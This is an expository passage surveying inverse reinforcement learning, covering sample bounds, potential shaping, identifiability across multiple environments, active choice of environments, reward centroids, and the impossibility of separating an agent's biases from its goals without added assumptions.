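At $\sigma = 0.1$, the first agent goes to C by mistake about once in 149 choices. It goes there 148 times as often as the second agent does, so one such mistake is enough to push the odds past 99 to 1. Earlier visits to B provide no evidence, so the observer has to wait for the mistake. Much less noise makes the wait very long, and a visit to C is only weak evidence if there is much more noise. An agent with consistent biases could mislead the observer, because the calculation assumes that mistakes follow the formula.

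### The cost of the whole feasible set

An observer who wants the entire feasible set, instead of a choice between two rewards, needs much more data. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that in the hardest problems any method needs a number of samples of the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right).$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in a run. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The permitted error, $\varepsilon$, is the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. If the dynamics are the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$.

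Each of these samples is a single transition. The observer picks any state, action and step, and sees one next state and one action the expert would take in the chosen state. A trace contains many transitions, but only from states the agent visited.

Because $\varepsilon$ is squared in the denominator, halving the error quadruples the number of samples. For 25 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, $\delta = 0.01$ and dynamics that don't change, the theorem's constants give a minimum of 57,000 samples on the hardest problem of this size for an error of 0.1, and 228,000 for an error of 0.05. The paper also analyses a simple method that samples everything equally often, and shows that the number of samples it needs grows in the same way, up to logarithmic factors. But the method's guarantee requires about 10 billion samples for an error of 0.1, so the formula is better for seeing how the number of samples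 grows than for planning an experiment.

The bound assumes that the observer already knows the expert's policy, so it covers only the data needed to learn the dynamics. Learning the policy takes comparatively little data. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, one observation of each state-step pair is enough. If the expert chooses at random among several optimal actions, the observer has to keep watching until each one has appeared. When each has a probability of at least 5%, 90 observations of a state leave less than a 1% chance of missing a particular action.

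This second requirement does not depend on the permitted error $\varepsilon$. The theory treats the expert as perfectly optimal, so any action the expert ever takes must be optimal, and its frequency is irrelevant. But for the noisy agent in the three rooms, the frequencies were the only evidence about A and C.

Ziebart and colleagues had a map, so they didn't need to learn the dynamics, but they couldn't ask a driver what to do at an arbitrary junction. Even an observer who could ask would need many answers. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* proves that the number of samples of the expert's behaviour needed to estimate the feasible set grows at least in proportion to the number of states, and the model of Pittsburgh has over 300,000 states. With traces alone, the observer also has to accept a weaker guarantee, because some states are so hard to reach that almost no trace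 includes them.

According to *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio showed in 2021 that identifying a reward within a finite set can take at least on the order of $S \log S$ traces. They considered problems with two actions, traces that start in every state equally often, and an expert whose action is always better than the other by some minimum margin.

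Ziebart and colleagues got useful predictions from about 1,850 trips because they assumed much more. Their model uses the same 22 weights for the choice at every junction, so a turn in one part of the city is evidence about how drivers behave everywhere else.

### Faster rates for noisy agents

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study models of this kind and count data in whole traces. They measure error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average log-odds per expert trace in favour of the true model over the recovered one. The 0.081 nats in the left-turn example is such a divergence.

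Earlier bounds on this kind of error shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of traces, so an observer needed four times as many traces to halve the bound. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of $1/n$, so doubling the number of traces is enough. The squared error in the weights also falls as $1/n$, so the error itself falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and halving it still takes four times as many traces. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate for the weights, apart from logarithmic factors, when the dynamics are deterministic and the expert fits the model.

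The result requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, a model that includes some noise, a large enough $n$, and an observer who knows the environment. Every change in the weights must also change behaviour, since no amount of data can reveal a change that doesn't. The traces don't have to cover all states. The expert doesn't have to fit the model exactly either, and if it doesn't, the recovered model approaches the best one that the features allow.

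The 22 taxi features do not meet the condition on the weights. Each road segment has one road type, one speed class and one lane count, so adding a bonus per mile to every road type and subtracting it from every speed class leaves the reward of every route unchanged. This is harmless, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis still applies to the roughly 20 weights that remain after such redundancies are removed.

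If the dynamics are deterministic and drivers behave as the model assumes, then by classical theory the average divergence between the recovered and true models is about $d/(2n)$ for $d$ weights and a large number $n$ of traces. For 20 weights and 1,850 trips, this is roughly 0.005 nats per trip, so distinguishing the two models with odds of 99 to 1 would take about 850 further trips. Yet the recovered model closely matched only 53% of the test trips. More trips of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because the error from limited data was already small. But in the companion paper, adding features for the time of day, the day of the week and traffic reports raised the share of correctly predicted turns from 91.0% to 93.2%.

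## The same agent in different mazes

More trips around Pittsburgh would have reduced an already small error, but they could not have revealed changes to the reward that don't affect how drivers behave there.

### A change that cancels out

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a large family of these changes in 1999, under the name *potential shaping*. Pick any function $\Phi$, the potential, that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward $R$ with

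$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on its next step. Over a run through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the extra terms add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so the sum telescopes. If the sum stops after $T$ steps, a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is left over, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Whatever the agent does, its total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where it started, so the best plan under $R$ is still best under $R'$. A noisy agent also behaves the same, because all the Q-values in a state shift by the same amount and its choices depend only on the differences between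 them.

In the three rooms, suppose the observer allows the reward to depend on the agent's move as well as its room. The true reward is 0 for a step that begins in A, 1 in B and 0.5 in C, wherever the agent goes next. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential of −1 in A and 0 elsewhere, shaping gives this reward instead:

| | Move to A | Move to B | Move to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
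| In B | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| In C | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Staying counts as a move to the current room. While all the doors are open, the two rewards produce the same behaviour, including mistakes. In the first section, a patient observer could rank A against C by counting a noisy agent's mistakes, but that observer assumed the reward depended only on the room.

If room B is locked from the outside, an agent in A or C that tries the door stays where it is. An agent with the true reward walks from A to C and settles there. An agent with the shaped reward does best to stand in A and try the locked door forever, because each attempt gives a reward of 1. A single trace with the door locked is enough to tell the two agents apart.

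This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping is harmless in every environment, because their shaping term uses the state that the agent actually reaches. A failed attempt on the door ends in A, so its reward should be 0.1, not 1. The table gives 1 because its values assume that the doors are open.

### What a new environment can settle

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity for perfectly optimal agents whose rewards depend only on the state. *Representational* ambiguity concerns only the reward's units and zero point, which do not affect behaviour in any environment. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the agent never had to reveal a preference in the observed environment, though it might have to in another.

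For an optimal agent, the order of the rewards at A and C is an experimental ambiguity: we can resolve it by locking B, but not by collecting more traces with B open. With B locked, the trace A, C, C shows that $R(C) \ge R(A)$, which cuts the feasible quadrant in half.

A constant reward survives every experiment, so Amin and Singh ask an algorithm to identify the reward only if it isn't constant.

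A ranking doesn't show how much better C is than A, but an observer who can build any environment can measure this. The observer fixes the scale by setting $R(A) = 0$ and $R(B) = 1$, then offers the agent in C a choice between staying there for good and taking a gamble that puts it permanently in B with probability $p$ and in A otherwise. The agent stays if $R(C)$ is at least $p$. If $R(C)$ is 0.3, the agent accepts the gamble at $p = 0.5$, refuses at 0.25 and accepts at 0.375. Each answer halves the range of possible values for $R(C)$, so seven answers locate it to within 0.01.

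Amin and Singh test all the states in parallel. They find the best state with a knockout tournament that compares many pairs of states in each environment, and they find the worst state in the same way. With 100 states, this takes seven environments for the best state, seven for the worst and seven for the gambles, or 21 in total. The observer has to see the whole policy in each environment.

They concede that no real experimenter has this much control, and then consider a grid where the experimenter can only build walls. In one of their examples, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may value only $x$, or it may also value another square, $y$, a little less. The experimenter then adds walls until $x$ is 11 steps away and $y$ is 4, and the agent goes to $y$. If the discount factor is 0.8, $y$ must be worth at least $0.8^7$, or about a fifth, as much as $x$.

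The simulations use a 10 × 10 grid in which one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. Ng and Russell's linear program, tried on 100 separate mazes with a range of penalties, misjudged some square's value by more than 5 even with the best combination of maze and penalty. The paper also proposes choosing mazes one at a time, each time taking the one guaranteed to remove the most from the set of rewards still consistent with the agent's behaviour. This rule needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy to remove nearly as much.

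### When two environments are enough

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what is left to learn when the agent is noisy. Their agent follows the same kind of noise formula as in the three rooms, and the observer knows the noise level $\sigma$, the dynamics and the whole policy $\pi$. The reward may depend on both the state and the action. They prove that the rewards that fit the policy are exactly those of the form

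$$R(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching $s'$. The function $v$ can be anything at all. It turns out to be the agent's value function, the total it expects from each state onwards, and its policy in one environment gives no information about it. Any two rewards that fit therefore differ by a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states. In the three rooms, the reward table has nine entries and the policy supplies six independent probabilities, so three numbers remain free.

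More traces don't help with these three numbers. If the agent can get from any state to any other, a single endless trace already visits every state infinitely often, so it reveals the whole policy.

A second environment with the same reward gives a second equation of this form, with its own value function. The two equations determine the reward up to an added constant if every non-constant change to the reward would alter at least one of the two policies. This is true of the three rooms when one layout is open and the other has B locked. A change to the reward that leaves both policies unchanged must come from a shift $w$ in the first value function and a shift $\tilde w$ in the second. Moves to A end in A in both layouts, so $w$ and $\tilde w$ must be equal. A move to B ends in B in one layout and leaves the agent where it was in the other, so $w$ must be the same in all three rooms. The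 two policies therefore determine all nine entries of the reward up to an added constant.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works for any two environments that pass the test. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the test into one that a computer can check before anyone watches the agent. They stack the two sets of dynamics into a matrix,

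$$\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix},$$

with one row of blocks per action. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of independent columns, is $2S - 1$ for $S$ states. For the three rooms it is 5, as required. In 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, again the required number. On a 100-square grid, it was enough to change how often a move goes astray. Even two agents in the same environment can suffice if one is more patient than the other, since the discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ may differ.

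These results assume that the observer knows both policies and both sets of dynamics exactly. Small errors in the dynamics can change the rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a version of the test with a safety margin. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

Cao and colleagues also extend a result by Kim and others, in which a deadline can replace a second environment. Suppose a noisy agent always starts in room A and makes just two moves, with no reward after the second. On its last move, only the immediate reward matters, so its choices show how the rewards within a room compare. On its first move, it also considers what it can earn from the next room, so its choices show how the rooms compare with each other. If the reward table stays the same for both moves, many two-move traces from one environment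 therefore identify the whole table up to a constant. In a long run, the deadline mainly affects the last few moves, so most of the trace adds little evidence of this kind.

### What no set of environments can settle

Rolland and colleagues also found that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. An agent might enjoy every step taken in a north wind, but if it can't influence the wind, it can't act on this preference.

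The missing information about the reward may not matter to an observer who only wants to predict the agent in a new environment. The observer needs only that every reward consistent with the observed behaviour gives the right prediction there. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this weaker requirement too. On a windy grid with 400 states, they found that observing agents under four different wind patterns was enough to plan optimally under any other pattern, and that observing more agents did not help. They suspect that four were enough because of the number of wind directions.

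Their other example is a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates for outside reasons. The matrix has rank 552 but would need rank 799. If they assume that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and new investment), that rules out enough candidate rewards for two environments to identify the weights exactly.

### Learning from surprises

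An observer acting on someone's behalf can't always wait until it has identified the reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a machine that performs one task after another for a person. Each task has its own known reward, such as one for parallel parking. The person also has a fixed, private reward that applies to every task, such as one for not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the person is surprised and demonstrates what the machine should have done.

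If the machine can choose the tasks, it can find the private reward with a number of demonstrations proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. It adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and checks whether the person still prefers to stay there, again halving the interval each time. It does this for all states at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states. The known task rewards also fix the units, so only an added constant remains undetermined.

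When the tasks arrive in an arbitrary order, the machine can't count on identifying the reward. If the same task comes up every day, it learns only about that task. It also needs only one demonstration, because it can copy the person from then on. Amin and colleagues therefore limit the number of surprises instead. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Every surprise shows that the true reward lies on one side of a cut through the centre, and the algorithm encloses that half in a new, smaller ellipsoid. With $d$ unknown rewards between −1 and 1, the number of surprises is at most

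$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a 5 × 5 grid with one square as the zero point ($d = 24$) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 6,300 surprises. It holds even if an adversary picks the tasks. They also prove that an adversary can force a number of surprises that grows as $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the algorithm may be far from the best possible.

In a more realistic version, the person demonstrates a single trace starting from the state where the machine went wrong, because a trace from the usual starting point might never reach that state. The machine then collects a batch of these traces before each cut, and the limit on the number of surprises grows by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

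### Choosing the next maze

Expert demonstrations are often expensive, but changing the environment can be easy. A robotics lab, for example, can change an object's weight more easily than it can hire a skilled operator for another hour. Villin and colleagues study an observer who has a fixed collection of environments and chooses which one to watch the agent in next. The agent is noisy, and its reward is a weighted sum of known features.

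In each environment, some changes to the weights don't affect the agent's behaviour, such as potential shaping and changes to the reward in states the agent can't reach. The remaining directions in weight space form the *identifiable subspace* of that environment. Some of these directions take more traces to measure than others, because the agent's policy responds less to changes in the weights along them.

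The method has a warm-up phase (step 1) and an active phase (steps 2 and 3):

1. Watch the agent in each environment in turn, then estimate the weights from all the traces.
2. Using this estimate, compute how much each environment would reveal about the directions that are still poorly measured.
3. Watch the agent in the environment that would reveal the most, update the weights and return to step 2.

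The warm-up is there because the information an environment provides depends on the true reward, so a poor early estimate could lead the observer to choose the wrong environments.

Villin and colleagues measure the error by planning with the learned reward in some environment and finding how much the resulting policy loses under the true reward. After $n$ rounds with $m$ traces each, the loss is at most of the order of

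$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm} + g_\perp B^2,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of directions that the available environments identify between them, $d_\star$ is a related number that also accounts for randomness in the dynamics, and $B$ limits the size of the weights. The bound requires that the warm-up take up at most half of the rounds and that $m$ not be too large.

Doubling the number of traces halves the first term but doesn't change the second. The factor $g_\perp$ measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that none of the available environments reveals, so it is zero for the environments in the collection. In the three rooms, if the observer can watch the agent only with all doors open and wants to predict its behaviour with B locked, the shaping ambiguity falls entirely in the second term. If the agent's noise differs from what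 the observer assumes, this adds another error that more traces can't remove.

In their first experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 traces, they tested each method on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "uniform" sets, rewards transfer about equally badly between all pairs of environments. In the "uneven" sets, some environments resemble each other and others are isolated.

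| Method | Uniform sets | Uneven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the uniform sets, almost all of the improvement over a single environment comes from variety, since rotating through the environments already reduces the loss from 18.18 to 3.15. Active choice matters much more in the uneven sets, where rotation keeps returning to environments that provide little new information. The theory doesn't fully explain this advantage, because its bound for active choice is better than its bound for rotation only when there are more environments than identifiable directions. Here there are only ten environments, and the reward has 100 separate weights.

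The last two rows show that, with data from one environment, behaviour cloning did better than IRL in both kinds of set. This fits poorly with the usual argument that rewards transfer better than copied behaviour. A reward picked from a large feasible set can be a worse guide to a new environment than a copy of the agent's behaviour.

The second experiment used sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 traces to reach the loss that rotation reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. Its warm-up took a third of the traces, which was too few to visit every maze once. The guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up, yet in both experiments the version without one did at least as well.

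The active rule often picked mazes in which walls block all three goals. In a solvable maze, the agent's moves mostly show how it values the goals, because it chooses most of them to reach a goal. When it can't reach any goal but still has room to move, a noisy agent wanders evenly in all directions, so the observer can rule out rewards that give some of the reachable squares a hidden value. This inference depends on the noise model, because a perfectly optimal agent with nothing to gain might move in any pattern, including one that looks purposeful.

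### When the environment can't be varied

An observer often has to act in one environment using data from another, with no way to collect more. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the options into three groups. Most methods pick one feasible reward and assume it is close to the true one. Cautious methods choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible rewards, but this policy can be hard to compute and too conservative. The third group chooses a policy that does well on average over the feasible rewards.

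A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy that does best on average over many rewards also does best under their average. But the feasible set has no outer limit, so the average depends on where the observer cuts it off. A common choice is to keep all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies, because more of the rewards in that range make them optimal. They instead limit the agent's values so that each policy is optimal for an equal share of the rewards.

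For an optimal agent with a deterministic policy, the average, or *centroid*, is then 1 for the action the agent takes in each state it visits and 0 for every other action there. In a state the agent never visits, each of the $A$ possible actions gets $1/A$. If the noisy agent from the previous sections can reach every state, its centroid is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is Cao and colleagues' formula with $v$ set to zero and the units dropped. Planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the true reward.

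If both the policy and the dynamics are deterministic, one long enough trace passes through every state the agent ever visits, so it gives the exact centroid for an optimal agent. If the dynamics are random, the observer needs enough traces to see even the rarest of these states. If the agent visits 25 states and the rarest appears in 5% of traces, 157 traces are enough to see all 25 with 99% probability.

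However, the centroid doesn't recover the agent's goal. In a simulation on a 10 × 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction keys in the new environment. An agent following the policy based on the centroid tried to repeat the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited, even though those actions now had the opposite effect.

The same happens in the three rooms after the trace A, B, B, B. In rooms A and B, the centroid gives 1 for moving to B and 0 for anything else, and in the unvisited room C it gives 1/3 for every move. If someone locks B, an agent following a policy based on this reward stays in A and tries the door forever. If a rule also forbids trying the door, the agent goes to C, where it gets 1/3 per step instead of the 0 it would get in A. That is the right choice for an agent with rewards (0, 1, 0.5), but an agent with rewards (0.5, 1, 0) should stay in A.

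## An agent whose rationality is unknown

So far, the observer has known how the agent turns its reward into behaviour, either optimally or with mistakes that follow a known formula. But people put things off, misjudge odds and forget their passwords. An observer who doesn't know in advance how a person errs has to infer both the goal and the errors from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone, however much of it they have seen.

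### A planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by its reward function $R$ and its *planner* $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. (A deceptive agent is one whose planner takes the observer into account.) The observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi$, and a pair $(p, R)$ is *compatible* with the behaviour if

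$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward $R$, some planner links the two. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$, which is all the theorem requires. Until the observer assumes something about the planner, behaviour therefore can't rule out a single reward. A Bayesian observer has the same problem, because the probability of the behaviour under a given reward is

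$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p),$$

and the observer can't compute it without first deciding how likely each planner is.

This matters most to an observer who wants to help. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy a helper follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward. For instance, if there are only two options, a helper who knows nothing can toss a coin, and its expected loss is half what it would be if it always picked the wrong one.

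Suppose the observer sees an agent take action $a$. Three very crude explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for $a$ | Reward for any other action |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |
| Always takes $a$, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |

The first agent greedily seeks $a$. The second hates $a$ and does it anyway, because its planner always picks what it likes least. The third wants nothing. A helper would make $a$ easier if they believed the first explanation, try to prevent it if they believed the second, and have no reason to do either if they believed the third.

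The same construction works for a whole policy. In each state, the reward is 1 (or −1, or 0) for the action the policy takes and 0 for every other action. The version with 1s is the centroid that Lazzati and Metelli compute for an optimal agent that visits every state. Maximising it reproduces the behaviour perfectly because it only records which action the policy takes in each state.

### Why more environments don't help

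Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's entire policy, so more traces would add nothing. More environments don't help either, though they can help with the ambiguity caused by potential shaping.

In the three rooms, the agent with rewards (0, 1, 0.5) goes to C when B is locked, which distinguishes it from the agent with rewards (0.5, 1, 0). A third agent has rewards (0, −1, −0.5) and a planner that minimises its total reward. Like the first agent, it goes to B when all the doors are open and to C when B is locked. It also makes the same choice as the first agent between staying in C and gambling on B or A, whatever the odds. Reversing both the sign of the reward and the direction of the planner does not change behaviour in any environment, so no experiment of the kind that Amin and Singh propose can tell the first and third agents apart.

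Seeing inside an agent doesn't necessarily help an observer infer its goal. Armstrong gives the example of a simple machine that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and then presses another. Even if the observer knows the machine's complete program, its goal might be to press the first button, with the switch overriding it, or to press the second, with the switch removing a constraint. Its goal could also be to press whichever button the switch selects.

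Knowing the agent's program does help in some cases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet. She may want to win the money, or she may want to lose in order to charm her opponent and have misjudged the strength of his hand. If her decision procedure estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants the money. If it estimates them from her opponent's manner and calls when they are bad, she wants to lose. But the observer has to know what the procedure's internal quantities represent, which is much harder to establish in a brain than in a labelled program.

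### Why simplicity doesn't help either

The crude explanations look contrived, so it is natural to prefer simpler ones, as scientists often do when many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length $K$ of the shortest program that produces an object.

Any program that produces a compatible pair can be turned into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. In the other direction, a program for the policy needs only a few extra lines to produce the planner that always returns $\pi$, together with a reward of zero. Writing $p_\pi$ for that planner and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the lengths of the two additions,

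$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

for every compatible pair $(p, R)$. The explanation on which the agent wants nothing is thus within a small constant of the simplest one available. The same is true of the two greedy explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than these, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are rational, and even one person's judgement can differ between occasions. This part of the argument is informal, and they call its conclusion a conjecture.

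The conjecture could be wrong, because a very complex pair can still be the shortest way to generate a very complex policy. If people really do choose by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain exactly that pair, and the crude explanations would then be slightly longer than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann's best evidence against this possibility is that nobody has found a short rule for inferring biases from behaviour, despite a very long search.

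The argument about the pair $(-p, -R)$ doesn't depend on the conjecture. Here $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign, so $-p(-R) = p(R)$. The program for this pair is at most a couple of minus signs longer than the program for $(p, R)$, however complex that is. A strict preference for short programs might still favour one pair, but which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic operation is minimising, $(-p, -R)$ could be shorter.

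The choice of language is also the main limitation that Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. One could design a language in which the true pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair needs an extremely long program. A pair's complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and which languages count as reasonable is an open problem. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help simplicity identify the true pair, because the planner that always returns $\pi$ runs as fast as the policy itself. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version of the argument, notes that the proof applies only to Kolmogorov complexity, so it suggests but doesn't prove that the penalties used in machine learning would fail too.

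### Adding modest assumptions

People often guess each other's goals correctly, so they must be assuming something that makes this possible. Readers of Armstrong's post replied that weak assumptions would be enough, such as that people are better than chance at getting what they want. That assumption excludes the negated pair. Armstrong agreed that a few such assumptions eliminate the crude explanations, but he expected many other wrong explanations that are simpler than the right one to remain.

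Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested the reply with simulated agents in 14 × 14 grids, where seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or prone to temptation. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve kinds in total. The observer received 8,000 policies and trained a neural network to act as the planner, assuming that an agent plans the same way in every grid. Two methods each added a further assumption. In one, the observer also received the true rewards for 7,000 of the grids. In the other, the observer first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the data.

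The table compares these methods against fixed assumptions. The middle column gives the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all twelve kinds of agent. The last column gives the share of an optimal agent's actions that the inferred planner and reward predicted correctly after the walls moved.

| What the observer assumes | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
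|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Rewards are known in 7,000 grids | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| The agent is close to optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Only that it plans the same way everywhere | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best, even in new mazes, but the reward it inferred was almost worthless. That reward earned the same 2.6% for all twelve kinds of agent, which suggests that it had little to do with what any of them wanted. The same training recovered a useful reward when it started close to optimality. The improvement therefore came mostly from this modest assumption, and choosing a method by its predictions alone would have meant choosing the wrong one.

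Learning the planner also gave worse results when the agent was optimal. An exact planning algorithm recovered a reward worth 98% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the neural network. The assumption that an agent plans the same way everywhere is also a strong one for people, who may be good at navigating and bad at budgeting.

### When the model of the agent is nearly right

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so an observer needs to know how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a small error can make the inferred reward very inaccurate. In their construction, the agent is strongly biased towards the actions that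 appear in the data and otherwise behaves as the observer expects. When actions vary continuously, the biased actions can occupy a tiny range, so the observer's model can be almost right overall and still lead to this large error.

Such a bias would be a strange coincidence. Hong and colleagues also proved a reassuring result for agents that respond smoothly to their rewards. Smoothly here means, roughly, that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make that action more attractive again. For these agents, the expected squared error in the inferred reward weights is at most a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's behaviour and the observer's model of it. In a test with a moon-landing game, ten people tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The error in the inferred position of the pad shrank as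 the observer's model came closer to how they played.

This helps an observer who already has roughly the right planner, but not one who must choose between planners that are far apart, such as $p$ and $-p$. It also assumes that the correct model would identify the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far an agent may depart from each standard model before the inference fails.

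Ordinary biases can be large enough to affect the inference. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent that looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model of the agent impaired the inference far more than the agent's irrationality did.

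### Closed cafés and late papers

Steinhardt and Evans collect everyday cases in which a reasonable-looking model of the agent gives the wrong goal. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes that people know the relevant facts infers that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the observer infers that they enjoy resetting passwords. If the observer thinks an action is available when it isn't, the agent will seem to be avoiding it on purpose.

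In their most detailed example, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort, finishing brings a reward $R$, and each day of delay reduces the reward very slightly. A fully rational agent would write the paper on the first day or not at all. Alice cares about the paper but waits until the ninth day. An observer who assumes that she is rational apart from random noise becomes very confident by the sixth day that $R$ is less than 1, meaning that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. When she writes it on the ninth day, the observer attributes the whole sequence to a lot of noise, and the estimate of $R$ returns to about where it started.

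A second observer allows that Alice may give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Shah and colleagues illustrate this bias with people who prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but prefer \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow. This observer never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. Considering more planners prevents the false conclusion but leaves the observer less certain about the goal.

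Bob, a long-term smoker, is a harder case. He would keep smoking even if an effective treatment became available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The hypothesis that he values smoking and the hypothesis that he is addicted and doesn't value it both predict his behaviour correctly in a wide range of circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would not find his true values even with data from infinitely many random scenarios.

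According to Rawat and Rust, an observer who knows an agent's reward can use its behaviour to infer what it believes. For example, a tennis player wants to win the game, so the player's choice of serves is evidence about which ones the player expects to succeed. Even when the reward is known, the observer has to restrict the beliefs the agent could hold.

### Plans longer than the record

Suppose a student spends 99 days on dull exercises to pass an exam on day 100. A record that ends on day 60 contains only the exercises, so it is perfectly consistent with the student enjoying them.

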